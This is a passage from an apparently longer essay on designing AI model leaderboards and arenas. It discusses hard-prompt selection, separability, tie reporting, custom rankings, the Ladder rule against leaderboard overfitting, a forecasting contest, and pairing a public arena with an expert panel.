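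That pair is an extreme example because Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from the switch to expert prompts than any of the other 138 models. Typical changes were much smaller. Both the prompts and the voters changed, so the comparison does not show whether the voters' expertise or the prompts' difficulty widened the gap. An expert board also has far fewer votes, so clones can more easily rise in the ranking by luck.

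Asking voters for reasons would make each vote more informative. HUMAINE partly does this by asking separate questions about different qualities. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and eighth for communication, so its developer could see that communication needed more work. Compar:IA collects reasons such as "clear formatting", but the July 2026 data did not link them to individual battles. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore could not check whether people who voted for bold text said they liked the layout.

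When voters don't give reasons for their choices, researchers have to guess them. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain why voters preferred Claude on data-processing prompts, and its explanation was Claude's precision with structured data. That is plausible, but no voter had said so. An optional question after the vote could ask for the reason and would take visitors one more click, though the people who answered might not be typical.

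### Prompts that separate models

Visitors to an arena type many uninformative prompts, such as "hi there". In May 2024 Chatbot Arena added a Hard Prompts category, which ranks models on the more demanding prompts (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*). The same group had already built a fixed test, Arena-Hard, from users' prompts.

The researchers began with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts that weren't in English. Software sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo scored each prompt out of seven, giving one point for each of these qualities: specificity, need for knowledge of a field, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and practical use. The researchers dropped prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from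 each of 250 remaining topics. Selection cost about $500, and testing a model with an AI judge cost about $20.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* measures separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs among 20 models, while the older MT-bench separated 22.6%. Chatbot Arena separated 85.8%, with more than 10,000 votes per model.

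Separability alone is not enough, because a judge with a consistent bias can confidently separate models in the wrong order. The researchers also applied their method to WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, and the random ones still separated 75.6%. But the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.915 for the selected prompts and only 0.455 for the random ones. So selection mainly brought the order closer to human voters' ranking.

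Difficulty alone is not enough either. If every model fails a question, it says nothing about which is best. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for building safety, security and privacy tests, therefore scores possible sets of questions on difficulty, separation, variety and novelty, and gives separation the most weight. It also combines discrimination (how well questions distinguish models) and stability (whether regenerated questions give the same ranking) in one formula:

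Q = 2 × stability × discrimination / (stability + discrimination)

A test with a discrimination of 0.9 and a stability of 0.3 scores 0.45, which is lower than the simple average of the two values, 0.6, so a high value on one cannot fully make up for a low value on the other. The formula does not include validity, which needs to be checked separately.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a more recent test, applies this approach to images. It uses 310 prompts from a public image arena, dating from January to March 2026. The researchers chose long prompts that combine several objects with colours, positions, counts and styles. These details make it easier to check whether an image follows the instructions, for example by counting the cups in it.

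These designs have little effect on participation, because visitors can still type whatever they like. But a fixed selection of prompts loses diagnostic value over time, so it needs regular replacement. In the Cohere experiment, training on arena conversations roughly doubled a small model's win rate on Arena-Hard.

### Tasks with an answer key

When a prompt has a definite answer, a site can check the models' responses against it and record the user's preference separately. Only about a third of the 8,035 mathematics prompts that Jung and colleagues examined had one. In the battles they could grade, both models were right 67% of the time and exactly one was right 23% of the time, so an answer key would leave most battles undecided.

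Votes still add information when both answers are right. Visitors picked a winner in 56% of those cases, perhaps for the clearer explanation. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall, but in mathematics it ranked first by votes and fourth by accuracy. Readers who see both mathematics rankings learn that people liked its explanations and that three models were right more often.

Evaluators can check programs and websites by running them. In November 2026, Arena described a method in which AI agents judge an application by using it, and reported that this improved evaluation. An agent can press every button, which few volunteers would do, but it may miss faults that would annoy a person.

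### Reporting two rankings, and ties

Changing the published table does not reduce the number of votes. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw ranking beside one adjusted for presentation, and choosing the adjustment in advance so that nobody can pick one that favours a particular model. Readers can then see which models' ranks depend on the adjustment. On Compar:IA in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was fourth with or without it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was 15th without it and 27th with it. Neither ranking is the correct one, so the site should also state what the adjustment removes, including any credit for a fuller answer.

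Arena uses its confidence intervals to mark ties between models. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), a test of how repetitive AI writing is, sorted 18 models into four groups in the same way, with six models in the best group.

Treating overlapping intervals as ties is a cautious rule. If two ratings each have a margin of 5 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 10. But the margin on the difference is only about 7 points, so the rule would call an 8-point gap a tie even though an ordinary test would detect it. Ties can also be inconsistent across three models. With ratings of 1,510, 1,503 and 1,496 and the same margins, the first model ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. Reporting a range of possible ranks for each model handles this better than assigning shared places. The likely drawback is less publicity, since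 a six-way tie for first is less newsworthy than a single winner.

### A leaderboard for one's own needs

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets readers choose which kinds of prompts count toward a model ranking. It sorts Arena's 2025 prompts into eight broad subjects, 53 narrower ones and 400 fine categories. Readers select categories, give some of them more weight and see how the ranking changes. They can click on a result to see the prompts behind it.

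Suppose model A wins 60% of its mathematics battles and 45% of its history battles, while model B wins 52% and 56%. If both subjects count equally, B leads by 54% to 52.5%. A tutor who cares more about mathematics could count it twice, and the same votes would then put A ahead by 55% to 53.3%.

Ten people with an average of 5.5 years' experience tried the interface in 45-minute video calls. They included engineers, a data analyst, a security consultant and a university lecturer. Each chose one of ten models for a particular job, such as tutoring or customer service, and received a gift card worth about $35. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories that mattered to them. Another dismissed Kimi's 100% win rate because it came from too few battles. A participant interested in school mathematics removed the advanced topics and paid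 little attention to a model's trouble comparing decimals, since students could probably manage that themselves.

The study shows that experienced people can use such a tool sensibly. It had no comparison group using an ordinary leaderboard, and nobody checked whether the chosen models worked well afterwards. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose categories that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A company could do this deliberately by searching for the mixture that puts its own model first.

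Small categories are noisy, too. The dataset has about 135,600 battles and 53 models, so an average model has around 97 battles in each of the 53 narrower subjects and 13 in each fine category. The standard error of a win rate is then about 5 percentage points in a narrower subject and 14 in a fine category. A custom leaderboard needs to show these errors prominently, because they grow with every category a reader removes.

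Even so, the overall ranking may suit few individual voters. Roongta and colleagues cite a study of 115 arena voters in which individual voters' Bradley-Terry rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall one. Noise could explain much of this disagreement, since few people cast enough votes to rank many models, and rankings made with Elo agreed better, at 0.43.

### The Ladder rule

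Prize contests have a different problem, because competitors use their scores to improve their next entry. Kaggle usually addresses this by splitting the hidden data in two. One part produces the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other decides the final result. This protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard that people follow.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly a public leaderboard score can mislead. Suppose a contest calculates its public scores from 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. An attacker submits 500 lists of random guesses and keeps the ones that score above 50%, which about half will do by luck. The attacker then submits a combined list that gives, for each question, the most common answer among the kept lists. Because each kept list matches slightly more than half of the public labels, the combined list will score about 58% on them. On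 new data it will score about 50%, because the guesses were random.

The Ladder rule blocks this by reporting a new score only when it is clearly better than the competitor's previous best. The organisers choose a step size, say one percentage point, and apply one test to every entry:

- If the new error rate is lower than the displayed one by more than a step, display the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
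- Otherwise, display the old rate again.

| Entry | Measured error rate | What the competitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 28% |

The competitor cannot tell whether the second entry was slightly better than the first or much worse. Someone who submits random lists will mostly see the same number and learn very little.

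Blum and Hardt proved that, however a competitor chooses the entries, the best score displayed by the Ladder is very likely to be close to correct. With k entries and n hidden labels, its error is, with high probability, at most proportional to (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). Under the ordinary system, the attack produces an error that grows with √(k/n). Going from a thousand entries to a million would multiply that error by about 32, but would raise the Ladder's limit on the error by less than 26%.

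No rule can remove the error completely. Even if a competitor fixes all the entries in advance, the best of many will have been lucky, as when a developer privately tests 27 equal variants. Blum and Hardt showed that this alone produces an error of at least order √(log k / n). Their own guarantee is weaker, since halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the four times implied by that bound. A randomised version in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reduces this to about 5.7 times.

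Choosing the step size in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new entry with the previous best entry, label by label, and requires an improvement of more than one standard error. They call this test a practical guide because the usual statistical assumptions fail when competitors learn from earlier scores.

They tested this version with a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, in which the Ladder score stayed close to the truth while the ordinary score became badly biased. They also replayed 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality. The rankings barely changed, with two entries in the final top ten swapping sixth and eighth place. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the rule does no harm when nobody is attacking.

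The rule is weaker against a competitor with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Clones cause a similar problem in arenas, and You-Rank-We-Rank addresses it by using each developer's ranking of its own models.

The Ladder may also make a contest less enjoyable, because people who improve by less than a step see no reward. Or it may discourage trivial changes and lead to better entries. Blum and Hardt leave that question open, and they could not answer it with their replay because the competitors had made their entries under the old rules.

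### Predicting what a model will get right

A contest can also rank how well people understand models instead of ranking the models. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* accepted entries from 1 September to 30 November 2026. Teams of up to six wrote programs that read a description of an AI system and a question, then estimated the probability that the system had answered correctly. The same model in two harnesses counted as two systems.

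The score for each prediction is

Brier score = (predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. If a system really has an 80% chance of answering correctly, predicting 0.8 gives an average score of 0.16, and predicting certainty gives 0.20. Honest probabilities therefore score best.

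To limit overfitting, the organisers score each entry on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 unreleased responses. Competitors therefore cannot use repeated scores to work out a fixed set of hidden answers, and the contest can give full feedback without a mechanism like the Ladder. The fresh draws add some noise to the scores. For a program whose predictions of 0.8 are all accurate, the average score over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.008, so two entries that differ by 0.01 may be equally good.

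A program that predicts well on new questions has captured something general about which systems fail at what, and that is closer to an explanation than a rank is. But if the recorded questions measure the wrong thing, even a perfect forecast of the results will not correct them. Entering the contest also takes much more effort than voting, since participants have to register by email and write working code. The rewards are workshop presentations and authorship of a joint paper, and the top ten teams must publish their code. The organisers planned to begin analysing the results on 1 December.

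### A small arena that measured its own noise

SlopBench's companion arena shows what a small team can do and the limits of good safeguards. Visitors see two answers to the same writing task and pick the "sloppier" one, or mark both. The site hides the models' names, randomises which answer is on the left, checks that the visitor is human, requires a minimum reading time and limits how often each person can vote.

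The 18 models had between 142 and 181 recorded games each. To test whether chance could explain the ratings, Roongta and colleagues simulated the same arena with 18 equally sloppy models. In the simulations, 90% of ratings fell between 1,424 and 1,577, as did 15 of the 18 real ratings. The gap between the highest and lowest real ratings was 209 points, and 13% of the simulations produced a larger one. The votes were therefore compatible with the models being equally sloppy.

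More votes would not have made the ratings more stable, because the site used the Elo system with a fixed step. A win between equally rated models always moves each rating by 16 points, so the ratings keep fluctuating however many votes are cast. Simulating 30 times as many votes left the spread almost unchanged. Fitting all the votes together with a Bradley-Terry model would solve this. The standard error would be about 27 points with the existing data, 16 points after 4,500 evenly distributed comparisons and 8 points after 18,000.

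Roongta and colleagues report other faults just as openly. The site's counter implies 260 more model appearances than the individual records contain, and they could not rebuild the ratings because the raw vote log was unpublished. Records of older votes do not show exactly which answers the visitor saw. Voters were unpaid, and the site had almost no information about them. Yet the companion website gives these crowd ratings 40% of the weight in its published score. Its ranking correlates at only 0.21 with the paper's, so a visitor who reads only the website sees a very different order without the warnings.

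### A public arena with a panel beside it

Several of these designs work better together. Suppose a site wants to compare ten leading models. In its public arena, users still write their own prompts and vote quickly. Each quarter, the organisers take the past month's prompts, remove greetings, duplicates and private information, and draw 400 at random from each of five subjects. They keep these 2,000 prompts secret and fix the sample, the weights and the analysis before anyone sees a result.

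Each developer names one released version of its model, and every model answers every prompt under the same settings. A recruited panel, with specialists for the technical subjects, then compares pairs of answers without seeing the models' names. Panel members choose the better answer, give a reason and mark factual errors. If a prompt has an answer key, the key settles correctness. The organisers publish all the results, then release the prompts and draw new ones for the next quarter.

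Detecting a 30-point gap four times in five takes about 2,100 comparisons for each model against the others, or 10,500 in all. At HUMAINE's rate of £2.25 per comparison, paying the panel would cost about £24,000. Specialists would cost more. Detecting 10-point gaps would cost nine times as much, so the site should use the panel to check large differences and treat small ones as ties.

The public and panel results may disagree because the prompts have a different mixture of subjects or because the judges are different. A third figure separates these causes, by giving the public votes the same mixture of subjects as the panel's sample. Imagine these results for two models:

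| Result | Model A's lead over model B | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Public votes | +10 points | ±6 |
| Public votes, with the panel's mixture of subjects | −2 points | ±8 |
| Panel | −30 points | ±21 |

The public prefers A, and the panel prefers B. Changing the mix of subjects accounts for 12 points of the difference. The other 28 points come from the judges and the conditions in which they judged. The margin of error on that figure is about 22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The panel's reasons might show that A makes more factual errors that visitors miss. The public result would still be useful to someone choosing a pleasant chat assistant.

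Dishonest votes in the arena could not change the panel's verdict, and a flood of prompts on one subject could not increase that subject's share of the sample. The public ranking would still need other defences against rigging. Giving every model the same prompts, like replaying collected attacks in red-teaming, keeps a model's score from depending on which questions people happened to ask it.

The main weakness is that panel members judge answers to other people's questions. A visitor who asked for a short poem may have wanted a joke, and the panel cannot know that. HUMAINE avoids this problem by letting people ask their own questions, but no two models get the same set. The site could let visitors add a line about what they wanted, which the panel would see. The panel's ratings would also be some weeks behind, and a model released the day after the sample closed would have only a public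 rating until the next quarter.

### Do stricter rules drive people away?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how stricter designs affect turnout. HUMAINE paid all its participants and gave them the same rules, so it provides little evidence about unpaid volunteers. The second DEF CON event had stricter standards of evidence and drew far fewer people than the first, but the events differed in too many other ways to tell why.

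A large arena could easily run this experiment. It could randomly show some visitors the usual vote and others a version that requires at least three turns or asks for their reasons, then count how many finish and how many return the following week. Arena has often changed its voting page, so it has had many chances to run such a test. It would also need to compare who stays, because a stricter page that kept only programmers would change whose preferences the site measures.

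Losing some votes may be acceptable, because wider gaps between models take far fewer votes to detect. If more careful judging widened a gap from 10 points to 20, a site could lose three quarters of its votes and still separate the models equally well. If it widened the gap only to 12 points, the site could lose about 30%.
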